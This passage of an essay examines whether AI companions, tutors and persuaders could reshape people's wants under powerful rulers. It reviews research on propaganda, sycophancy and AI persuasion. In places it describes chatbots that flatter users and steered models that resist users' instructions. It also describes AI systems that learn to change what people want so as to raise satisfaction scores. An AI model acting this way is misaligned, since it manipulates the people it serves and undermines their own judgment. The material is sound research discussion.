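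They also can't show that propaganda caused the difference. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* reports that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought indoctrination in schools might explain it, but so might getting used to a large public sector. Rulers who guaranteed everybody housing and food for forty years might therefore change people's political attitudes without propaganda, and without intending to. The definition of preference shaping used here would count that if they did it systematically.

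### The case that propaganda mostly fails

Sceptics hold that propaganda rarely persuades anyone, and that when it seems to work it is mostly telling people what they already believe. The Beijing students provide some good evidence for this view. After a lifetime of official schooling and censored news, 69% of those whom Chen and Yang asked directly at the start would not say that they completely trusted the central government. A list experiment gave nearly the same figure, 70%, so few of them seem to have been hiding their views. Complete trust is a lot to ask, and the students rated the government fairly well on a sliding scale, but they had not accepted everything they were told.

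Efforts to persuade people in democracies often do badly too. In an American experiment that Chen and Yang cite, giving partisan newspapers to randomly chosen people didn't change their knowledge, opinions or voting. Researchers often compare such results using a persuasion rate, which is the share of people not already holding a view who adopt it after exposure. One estimate for the American channel Fox News is 3 to 8%.

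Chen and Yang's median persuasion rate of about 45% is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it looks, because it measures the effect of getting around censorship. Most of what the students read was new to them, and a new fact can change the mind of someone who would ignore a slogan they had heard many times. The American newspapers and Fox News, by contrast, reached people who already had plenty of other sources.

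So even if the sceptics are right that it is hard to persuade people, governments still do a lot by keeping information from them. A woman standing outside an empty shop won't believe a slogan saying that the shops are full, but it is much harder for her to judge how often officials take bribes in another province, or whether a protest took place there. In Ruth's terms, much of the Chinese government's success has come from hiding the alternatives.

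The textbooks are the hardest case for the sceptics, since they apparently did persuade people. Students had to study them and were examined on them, and the books covered subjects most teenagers have little experience of, such as the merits of free markets. A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that a textbook could make anyone stop wanting food, friends or respect.

None of these studies found a state removing a basic want, though none was really designed to look for it. The Beijing results suggest that the students' deeper standards had survived. They thought worse of the government when they read about its failings, which they would hardly have done unless they already cared about honest officials and clean water. If the government had conditioned them as Mina's nurses conditioned her, the articles would have bored them.

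Mina's rulers also have more control than any of these governments had. In every case people kept some source of wants and opinions that the state didn't control, whether a roommate, a foreign broadcast or their parents. The young Germans who took their views on redistribution from parents raised under communism show how much a family can pass on even after the society around it has changed, and that can include views the rulers dislike.

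## What AI companions, tutors and persuaders do to wants

An AI system can adapt to each person and reply to their doubts, which a television channel or a textbook can't do, so it might succeed where propaganda has mostly failed. Nearly all the evidence comes from chatbots that companies run or that researchers set up for volunteers, and it covers weeks or months. There is more evidence on companions and persuaders than on tutors.

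### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to go on having it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy each cigarette less and still crave it as much as ever. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting also separate when people talk to a chatbot that tries to befriend them.

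They needed a way to make one chatbot warmer or cooler by controlled amounts. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair tried to build a relationship with the user, and the other avoided doing so. They then added the vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta:

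new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. At 1 it jokes, expresses feelings and shows a personal interest in the user, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The experiment used five levels, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. In a preliminary test, 297 people rated the chatbot steadily warmer as λ rose and found its replies about equally coherent at every level.

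In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics. In a second experiment, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

After each session, people rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

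Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. People with warm versions scored 6 points higher, and sadness rose by about 2 points a week overall, slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it rather than leave. People who had used warm versions also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm version had no discernible effect of this kind a month later.

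The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimated effects were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, each with a margin of error of about 0.05, so a large benefit is very unlikely.

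So the warm chatbot raised wanting while liking fell, which is the opposite of contentment. Suppose Ruth gets 4 units of pleasure from each evening's chat with her companion and wants the chat with a strength of 1. After a month, she gets 3 units and wants it with a strength of 2. If she gets her chat, it now does her more good according to a theory that adds up satisfied wants, but less according to a hedonist. If the companion goes offline, the first theory implies that her unmet want counts against her twice as heavily as it would have a month ago. She is starting to resemble Parfit's addict, although her case is far milder.

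Judging by changes in their own ratings, 23% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but 45% came to both want and like it more. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up wanting it more and liking it less. The figure was one in 11 for people who had a warm version and also discussed personal matters. The average fall in liking was small, at about 3 points out of 100. Some sadness at the end of a daily routine is not very ominous, since people also feel sad when a holiday ends.

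Rulers wouldn't get the most attachment by making a chatbot as warm as possible. Its appeal and people's attachment to it both peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. But ordinary chatbots are already close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were warmer, with the median 2025 model at about 0.28. They suggest that companies may be making models too warm because they train them on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. This is another reason to distrust approval ratings, since users also approved of conversations that put their judgment at risk.

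### Whether companions cure loneliness

Other studies are more favorable to companions. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that feeling heard helped explain this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that a companion eases loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as a human stranger does. It also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion had better emotional well-being at the end than students without one.

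These findings are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. The relief people felt right after a conversation resembles the brief lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues found. The student study compared having a companion with not having one, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and the cold ones might have helped people too. However, people who discussed personal matters with a chatbot for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to one only once. That comparison is weaker than the others because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

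*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes another study, in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. According to the summary of research in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but heavy, dependent use can crowd out human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people who already lack support.

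*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users for longer and found a less favourable picture. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and they came to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Those who kept this up had slightly lower well-being, and most of the difference was associated with spending less time with other people in person.

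Nobody assigned these people to use Character.AI, so the cause could run the other way. People may turn to a chatbot because they have lost touch with their friends. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for people's well-being at the start, but they asked about time with other people only in the second survey. About 63% of the original group didn't take that survey, and those who did weren't typical, because they had been less happy and had used Character.AI less at the start.

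If rulers only want Ruth to be calm tonight, a companion may well be enough. If they want her to be satisfied with her life, present companions look like a poor tool. They might do better with companions designed for lasting satisfaction, which commercial chatbots mostly aren't. People in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues came to like the cold, formal versions more as the weeks passed, so a companion that isn't designed to be loved might be easier to live with.

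### Flattery

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The study also gave the models posts from an internet forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong.

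In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a version that didn't flatter, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The published article (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which participants were again less willing to make up after a single conversation with a flattering chatbot.

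Someone who stops wanting to apologise has changed in what he wants, but the change is probably shallow. It would presumably go away if he came to believe he had been wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for slower effects. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. These involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, where flattery was most likely to do harm.

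By the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but the chatbot had changed what the flattered group compared their friends with. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, while the gap in the flattered group was only 0.13.

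Rulers who wanted Ruth to be satisfied might try to lower her standard of comparison. This chatbot seems to have raised it, so that friends who hadn't changed became less satisfying. The effect was small. It could help the rulers if Ruth came to rely more on the companion they provide, but she would also be less pleased with the rest of her life.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% still chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

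However, more flattery doesn't always please people more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of a chatbot, and the default, which had no instructions to flatter or be objective, scored highest for satisfaction (4.41). The version with an objective manner scored lowest (3.76), and people also felt less respected by it. So a company that followed its users' ratings would have good reason to avoid that manner, even if it never set out to flatter anyone.

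Telling people that a chatbot is flattering them may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them. If that holds for other kinds of influence, rulers could be open about what Ruth's companion was doing without making it less effective.

### Persuaders

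AI companions may change what people want without anyone intending it, whereas AI persuaders are used to change minds deliberately. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI persuades better than skilled humans (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the randomly chosen online workers, who competed for £10. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

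| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters again, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations, and see what the AI would have said at each point. It may have helped slightly, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual human did reliably better than the AI.

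The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A group's persuasiveness closely tracked the number of checkable claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one made 12. The link was weaker when they counted only accurate claims. People could barely tell when a persuader was getting things wrong.

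Of the people who started out against a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, which might surprise sceptics about propaganda. That is far above the estimate for Fox News, but the two figures measure different things. The people who talked to the AI were paid to sit through the conversation and answered minutes afterwards, and some would have changed their answers anyway.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

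One conversation, then, has a small effect. If the AI's effect had faded at a steady rate over ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months, but it could equally have lost most of its strength in the first week. A companion that talks to Ruth every evening could renew its effects, so they wouldn't need to last that long. The total effect probably wouldn't be 1.9 points times the number of evenings, since hearing an argument a second time probably does less than hearing it the first time. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or increase it.

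These three experiments measured opinions, which can change while basic wants stay the same. The fourth came closer to measuring wants, because it involved money. People talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, so it may only have told people who already wanted to help children that a small gift would do more than they thought. About four and a half months later, when participants had another £1 to divide, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

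### Tutors and the people who control them

It is hard to find an experiment that gave pupils an AI tutor for a school year and then measured their political opinions, let alone their wants. The nearest evidence comes from the persuasion experiments on adults. In those, false claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changing their minds. These are correlations, but they suggest that a steady supply of true facts about civil wars and corrupt politicians from Daniel's tutor might move him as far as invented ones would.

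The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Pupils know less than adults about most issues, though they may also pay less attention. A tutor would also have years to persuade them, and Chinese textbooks seem to have shifted students' views even though a textbook can't answer questions.

A tutor might even change a student's beliefs without arguing for the change. People who spent four weeks with one of the warm chatbots came to rate AI systems as more likely to be conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, although their conversations were about their lives or British politics. A single session had no such detectable effect a month later. Daniel might pick up an attitude to authority from the way his tutor talks to him, whatever the lessons are about.

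Governments can influence chatbots through the law. Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Such a rule limits what a chatbot may say, but no experiment on the scale of the Beijing study of foreign news seems to have tested how years of using the chatbot affect people.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that whoever builds the most persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if everybody had equal access to it. If Ruth and her rulers used the same system, but it argued well for the government and badly for elections, her access wouldn't help her much. The researchers offer this as a warning about a possible future and didn't test it.

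There is better evidence that owners can change a companion that people already care about. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, analysed nearly 42,000 posts and comments from an online community for people with AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Companies' model replacements and new restrictions disrupted relationships more than the opinions of friends, online communities or the public did. People tried to get their companions back by writing instructions for the new model or moving to another company's.

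If her rulers ran all the companions, Ruth couldn't switch to one they didn't control. She might also be unable to change how hers behaves by telling it to. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who told a chatbot halfway through a conversation to be friendlier or more like a tool. Ordinary models that had received written instructions about their manner shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the model with the steering vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The researchers wanted this resistance so that participants couldn't undo their experiment, but rulers could use the same technique to stop Ruth from talking her companion into discussing politics.

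### Wants over several years

None of these experiments tracked a basic want, such as wanting a say in how one is ruled, and no published study seems to have done so over several years. Their longest follow-ups lasted about ten months for political opinions and about a year for companion use and well-being. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion stopped at one or two months. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects of flattery would grow or level off over months or years.

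The gap has ordinary causes. Chatbots that people want to talk to every day have been widely available only since late 2022. An ethics committee would also be unlikely to approve a five-year attempt to make volunteers stop caring about politics.

There would be no such study whether or not AI can remove a basic want, so its absence is almost no evidence either way. Without one, anyone who claims that AI companions are already making people indifferent to politics, or that people's deepest wants are safe, is guessing. The effect of one 14-minute conversation fades, but that is a poor guide to the effect of years of conversations. East Germans' views on what the state should provide have lasted for decades, but East Germans lived under communism for about forty years.

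The limited evidence is about adding wants. The volunteers with warm chatbots became somewhat keener on having an AI companion in future, a new or stronger want that a company or a ruler can satisfy cheaply. This would be like adding the nightly show for Ruth, who would still want a say.

To find out whether AI can also remove a want, researchers would have to ask several thousand people what they would give up for a vote that counts, an honest newspaper or an evening with friends. They would then randomly assign some of them to AI companions that change the subject whenever politics comes up, and ask everyone again each year. Asking what people would give up is important because someone who has decided that voting achieves nothing might still give up a lot for a vote that worked. The researchers should also take the companions away at the end and ask again a year later, to see whether the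 old wants return.

This would work for adults, who can say what they want before they start using a companion. For children who have had a companion since they learned to talk, the researchers would need a comparison group who grew up without one. Such a group may soon be hard to find in some countries. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had already used an AI companion.

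## Why a ruler would shape wants rather than meet them

Even if AI could remove a want like Ruth's, her rulers would need a reason to remove it. Changing what millions of people want takes effort, and if those people can't vote, strike, leave or revolt, it isn't obvious what the rulers would gain.

### Four policies

Suppose a ruler owns an automated economy and has ten million powerless subjects. He could neglect them. He could provide for them by supplying food, medicine and entertainment, and leave their wants alone. He could provide those things and also shape their wants, so that they stop wanting whatever he won't supply. Or he could shape their wants instead of providing, by teaching them to be happy with smaller homes and worse medicine.

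Rulers who don't depend on their people's work have sometimes been generous and sometimes not. Some expect such rulers to be neglectful. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, follows Kulveit and colleagues in comparing the future to states that live on oil money. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens.

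Suppose a comfortable life costs the ruler $20,000 per person each year at today's prices. A full program of shaping wants, with companions, schools and personalised news, costs $1,000 and can make people content with half as much. Now suppose AI cuts all these costs by 99%.

| Policy | Yearly cost per person today | Yearly cost per person after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | $0 | $0 |
| Provision | $20,000 | $200 |
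| Provision with shaping | $21,000 | $210 |
| Shaping instead of provision | $11,000 | $110 |

Today, shaping people's wants instead of meeting them would save a ruler $9,000 a person, which is a strong temptation. After AI, it would save $90. If the economy produces $100,000 a person, that is less than a tenth of one percent of output. The saving would be smaller still if shaping got cheaper more slowly than food and medicine. If the shaping program still cost $100 a person, both policies would cost $200 and the ruler would save nothing.

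Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that a very rich world might need only a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, to keep the poor in great comfort. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar point about AI systems that have taken over from humans. Looking after us would take very little of their resources, but they would still have to care about us a little, and the same seems true of human rulers.

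A ruler who resented spending even $200 a head on meeting people's wants would have no reason to shape those wants instead, unless he also needed to keep people satisfied, because neglect costs nothing. The main exception is for things that stay scarce. A ruler who wanted the whole coast for himself might find it useful to teach people to dislike the sea, much as Huxley's planners taught the Deltas to dislike flowers.

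### Wants that abundance cannot meet

After AI, a ruler who already provides for people can also shape their wants for only $10 more per person, which removes wants that no amount of goods would satisfy. The clearest example is Ruth's want for a say in government, which the ruler can't meet without losing his power. He could let her vote on the clinic's opening hours, but she wants more than that.

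A ruler also can't satisfy his subjects' want for equal standing with him. He can treat them equally with one another and be polite to all of them, but they are not his equals as long as they live by his permission and he doesn't live by theirs. Someone who minds this will still mind it after being given a bigger house.

People also want others to need them. A ruler can invent jobs, but a man who learns that a machine redoes his work every night probably won't feel useful. If the ruler really did need his work, the man could go on strike, so he would no longer be powerless. But this want is easier to meet than the other two because it doesn't have to involve the ruler. Mina's choir needs its altos, and children need their parents. Only a person who wants the country to need her, as a doctor or an engineer might, would have to go without.

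### Rulers who manage beliefs

Modern dictators have had good reasons to influence their people, but they have mostly worked on beliefs rather than basic wants. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that the typical twentieth-century dictator ruled by fear, while many recent ones, such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, have survived by convincing people that they govern well. Hitler and Stalin, by contrast, tried to remake their citizens' goals and values.

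Guriev and Treisman collected data on rulers of non-democracies who lasted at least five years. Among those who took power in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year under their rule, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share of non-democracies with an official ideology fell from 42% in 1983 to around 20% in the following two decades. The newer rulers also talk like elected politicians. Words about violence made up 1.41% of the speeches of dictators like Stalin and Franco, but only 0.51% of those of rulers like Chávez and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, and 0.65% of those of democratic leaders.

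*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a ruler who is either competent or incompetent. A small, informed elite knows which, but the public has to judge from its living standards and what it hears. If the public decides he is incompetent, it overthrows him. He can pay for propaganda, censor the press or buy the elite's silence, but this spending lowers the public's living standards.

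In Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017, people with degrees in the countries with the least press freedom were almost 8 percentage points less likely than people without degrees to say that the media were free. In authoritarian countries, graduates also approved less of their leaders, although they were more satisfied with their own lives. Their disapproval therefore probably came from knowing more about the government rather than from being less happy.

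This account has limits. Treisman accepts in The Conversation that such rulers may return to violence in a crisis, as Putin has. An interviewer for Project Syndicate notes that Guriev and Treisman classify China's Xi Jinping differently, because he uses information to target repression more accurately. The most important limit here is the ruler's motive. In the model, he cares about his reputation because the public will remove him if it thinks badly of him. If the public couldn't remove him, propaganda would be a waste of money.

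Better surveillance can weaken a ruler's motive to meet people's wants even when they still have some power. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that reached Chinese counties at different times. The system led counties to spend more on public security, arrest more activists, and spend less on welfare, farming and other public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its most determined opponents has to keep everybody fairly happy so that moderate people won't join them. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

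Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on resource wealth, and a ruler with an automated economy would resemble an oil state in this respect. Still, the Chinese local governments didn't respond to better technology by trying harder to win people over.

### A ruler who needs a majority

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what an elite would do if AI made it cheap to change public opinion. In the model, the elite chooses between two policies, such as building a dam or not building it. Its preference can change at random from year to year as circumstances change. It needs majority support to enact the policy it prefers, but if opinion splits exactly in half, it can choose either one. It can pay to move opinion, and the cost is convex, meaning that each extra point costs more than the last.

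Suppose moving opinion by *n* points costs *n*², and the elite values getting its preferred policy at 900. If 65% of people want the dam and the elite doesn't, it will pay 15² = 225 to bring support down to 50%. It stops there because going further would cost more and gain nothing.

The elite also has a reason to spend money when the public already agrees with it. Suppose 65% want the dam, the elite wants it too, and there is one more year to plan for, with an even chance that the elite will change its mind. If it does nothing now, it has a one in two chance of having to pay 225 next year, or 112.5 on average. If it moves *x* points of opinion against the dam now, its expected total cost is

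*x*² + ½(15 − *x*)²

The elite's expected spending is lowest at *x* = 5, where it pays 25 now and an average of 50 later. So the elite will pay to make people agree with it less.

Kunievsky proves that with a single elite and an unlimited future, this pull towards an even split in opinion never goes away. The elite may leave opinion where it is if persuasion costs too much, but it never moves opinion further from an even split, and it keeps opinion evenly split once it gets there. When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion at least as far towards an even split as before.

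Rivalry can have the opposite effect. If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, then with the same numbers, one of them might push support for its side up to 80%, because the other would have to spend 30² = 900 to move it back 30 points and would gain only 900 by doing so. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock". In the simulations, these positions stop holding once persuasion is cheap enough for either side to overturn any majority, and opinion moves back towards an even split.

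These are opinions about policies, and people could change their minds about a dam without changing any basic want. Kunievsky also leaves out the damage that division does, such as political violence. But the result is a useful correction to the idea that any ruler with powerful tools of persuasion would want everyone to agree, because one who needs votes may prefer a public he can easily sway either way.

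### The same ruler without the majority rule

Kunievsky keeps the majority rule throughout. Without it, the elite could build the dam or not as it pleased, and would get 900 every year whatever people thought. Spending 25 on persuasion would leave it with 875 that year and bring no gain in later years. The same is true of any other amount, so the elite would do best to spend nothing, however cheap persuasion became.

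In this model, elites manipulate people only because people can still refuse them something, so elites would have no reason to manipulate a population that had lost even that power.

The conclusion depends on assuming that the elite cares only about its policy and its costs. Suppose it also gets a small benefit *b* from each point by which it raises contentment, and that raising contentment by *n* points costs *kn*². Its best choice is then *n* = *b*/2*k*. With *b* = 1 and *k* = 1, it raises contentment by half a point, which nobody would notice. If AI cuts *k* to 0.01, the same slight preference leads it to raise contentment by 50 points. If *b* is zero, it does nothing however low *k* falls, so when shaping wants costs very little, it matters a great deal whether rulers have a slight reason to do it or none.

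### Why an indifferent ruler might not bother

There is a good case that a ruler would have no reason to shape the wants of a powerless population. Suppose Ruth is angry about her clinic. Her anger used to matter to the ruler because she could vote or strike, and because her cousin was in the army. Once none of that counts, her anger hardly affects him, and he can ignore it.

Most of the motives in the books and studies depend on people having some power. The World State in *Brave New World* conditions Deltas because it needs them to do Delta work and buy things, but a ruler with machines needs neither. Guriev and Treisman's dictators fear a revolt, and Kunievsky's elite needs a majority. Xu argues that dictators dislike even harmless protests because disorder slows the economy and leaves them less to take, but this doesn't apply to an economy that runs without people.

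Shaping also takes work that isn't included in the table. Somebody has to design the program, monitor it and deal with the results when it goes wrong. A ruler who is busy with his rivals or with space travel could reasonably decide to send everyone food and medicine and think no more about it. Ruth would then have 3 of her 4 wants met for the rest of her life, and she would be free to complain.

But an indifferent ruler wouldn't send the food either. By the figures above, shaping Ruth's wants costs $10 and feeding her costs $200, so a ruler who doesn't care enough to spend the $10 is unlikely to spend the $200. Any ruler who does provide food must have some reason for it, and whether he would also shape wants depends on that reason.

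### Motives that might remain

A ruler may shape his subjects' wants because he is afraid of losing power. No ruler can be certain that his machines will always obey him, or that a rival won't recruit his discontented subjects. Suppose he would pay a trillion dollars to stay in power, and that shaping would remove a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of losing it. Shaping is then worth $100 million a year to him, or $10 for each of his ten million subjects, which is exactly what it costs. If the risk is 1 in a million, shaping is worth only 10 cents per subject, so it isn't worth the cost.

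Surveillance and armed machines may also reduce the same risk more reliably than shaping wants does. And if his real danger comes from the engineers who maintain the machines, he has more reason to shape their wants than Ruth's. So fear seems a fairly weak motive once his power is secure. It is much stronger while he is still taking control, when he needs some workers and hasn't tested his guards. A program he started then could easily outlast the danger, since governments often keep agencies going long after the original reason for them has gone.

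A ruler who cares about his subjects is more worrying in one way, because he is among the rulers most likely to provide for them. Suppose he sincerely thinks that elections would end in disaster. He sees that Ruth spends an hour a day miserable about having no say, and he knows that her companion could end this. Leaving her miserable might look cruel to him. Kunievsky's model allows for an elite that wants the best for everyone, and in *Brave New World* Mond talks as if he were part of one. This motive doesn't weaken as people lose power, and it might grow stronger, because nobody is left who can tell the ruler he is wrong.

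A ruler who really cared about Ruth might care about her wants as well as her moods. He could ask her whether she would like to stop minding, and accept it if she said no. Some rulers would do that. But a ruler who has already overruled ten million people about elections, believing it was for their own good, may not find it hard to overrule Ruth about her feelings.

He may also want to keep a promise, or at least appear to. If he has guaranteed that every subject will be satisfied, he is breaking that guarantee as long as Ruth wants a say and doesn't have one. He can keep it without losing power only by getting rid of her want. So a guarantee of satisfaction could give him a new reason to shape wants.

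This works only if something makes the ruler care about the wording of his promise, because a ruler whom nobody can punish could ignore it altogether. Other powerful people might hold him to it, he might be proud of keeping his word, or he might have handed the job to AI systems that carry out their instructions exactly. He might also want his subjects to admire him, which would give him a reason to shape their opinions of him even if he had promised nothing.

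The last possibility is that a ruler reshapes people's wants without intending to. A ruler who provides for ten million people without taking much interest in them will leave the work to AI systems, and he has to give those systems some measure of success. Few complaints and high satisfaction are obvious choices, and either would reward Ruth's companion for distracting her from politics.

An indifferent ruler has no reason to shape Ruth's wants on purpose, but his systems could still do it by accident, and he has no reason to check whether they are. If the measure shows 94% satisfaction, nothing prompts him to look further.

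How far such drift would go is uncertain. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested showed little sign of it, and the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues increased attachment but not happiness. Systems that learn from people's reactions in the moment may produce subjects who are attached to their companions but still want a vote. A system that could measure satisfaction over years and test ways of raising it on ten million people would be much more likely to discover that it could remove their desire for a vote.

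## What a welfare guarantee would have to promise

If a promise to satisfy people's wants can give rulers a reason to change those wants, its wording matters. "Everyone will have what they want" leaves open whose wants count, and as of what time.

If the rulers guaranteed only average welfare, they could raise the average by sending the unhappiest people away, as Mond sends dissenters to islands in *Brave New World*. A guarantee to each person, wherever that person lives, would rule this out. But even a guarantee to Ruth alone would be ambiguous, because it could refer to the say in government she wanted at thirty-nine or the nightly show she wants at forty-one.

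### Bob and the conspiracy theories

People who build AI assistants have the same problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study assistants that can change what their users want. Engineers usually describe a person's wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each thing the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues instead give each person several possible reward functions, and the assistant's actions affect which one the person has.

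In their main example, a system chooses each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first day scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives every further day a score of +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Assuming that a day without conspiracy theories scores 0, *n* days with them score

−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2)

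That comes to −100 for one day, 0 for two and 800 for ten. So a system that adds up Bob's daily scores and plans more than two days ahead will start at once and never stop. The original Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result that doesn't depend on the numbers in their example. Suppose a person has two possible sets of wants, and a system can switch her permanently from one to the other. If her average score after the switch would be higher than any average she could reach without it, a system that maximizes the sum of her scores will switch her, provided it plans far enough ahead. If the switch is painful, the system only has to plan further ahead.

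Ruth, for example, scores 2 a year without a say in government, if we subtract her unmet wants from her met ones. Suppose a year of conditioning would be so unpleasant that it scored −10, but afterwards she would want the show instead and score 4 a year. After *n* years, her total would be −10 + 4(*n* − 1) with conditioning and 2*n* without it. The totals are equal after seven years, and conditioning is ahead from the eighth. Giving her a vote would score higher than both, but her rulers have rejected that option. A guarantee with no end date would give conditioning enough time to come out ahead of leaving her alone.

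### Five wordings

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue. Five of them translate fairly directly into promises rulers could make, and the table applies each promise to Bob.

| What the rulers promise | Ten days of conspiracy theories | Ten days without |
|---|---|---|
| People will get what they want at each moment | 800 | 0 |
| People will be satisfied in the end | 1,000 | 0 |
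| People will get what they want today, as we sign | −1,000 | 0 |
| People will get what they would have wanted without our influence | −1,000 | 0 |
| We will do only what every possible version of a person likes at least as much as our doing nothing | Forbidden | Allowed |

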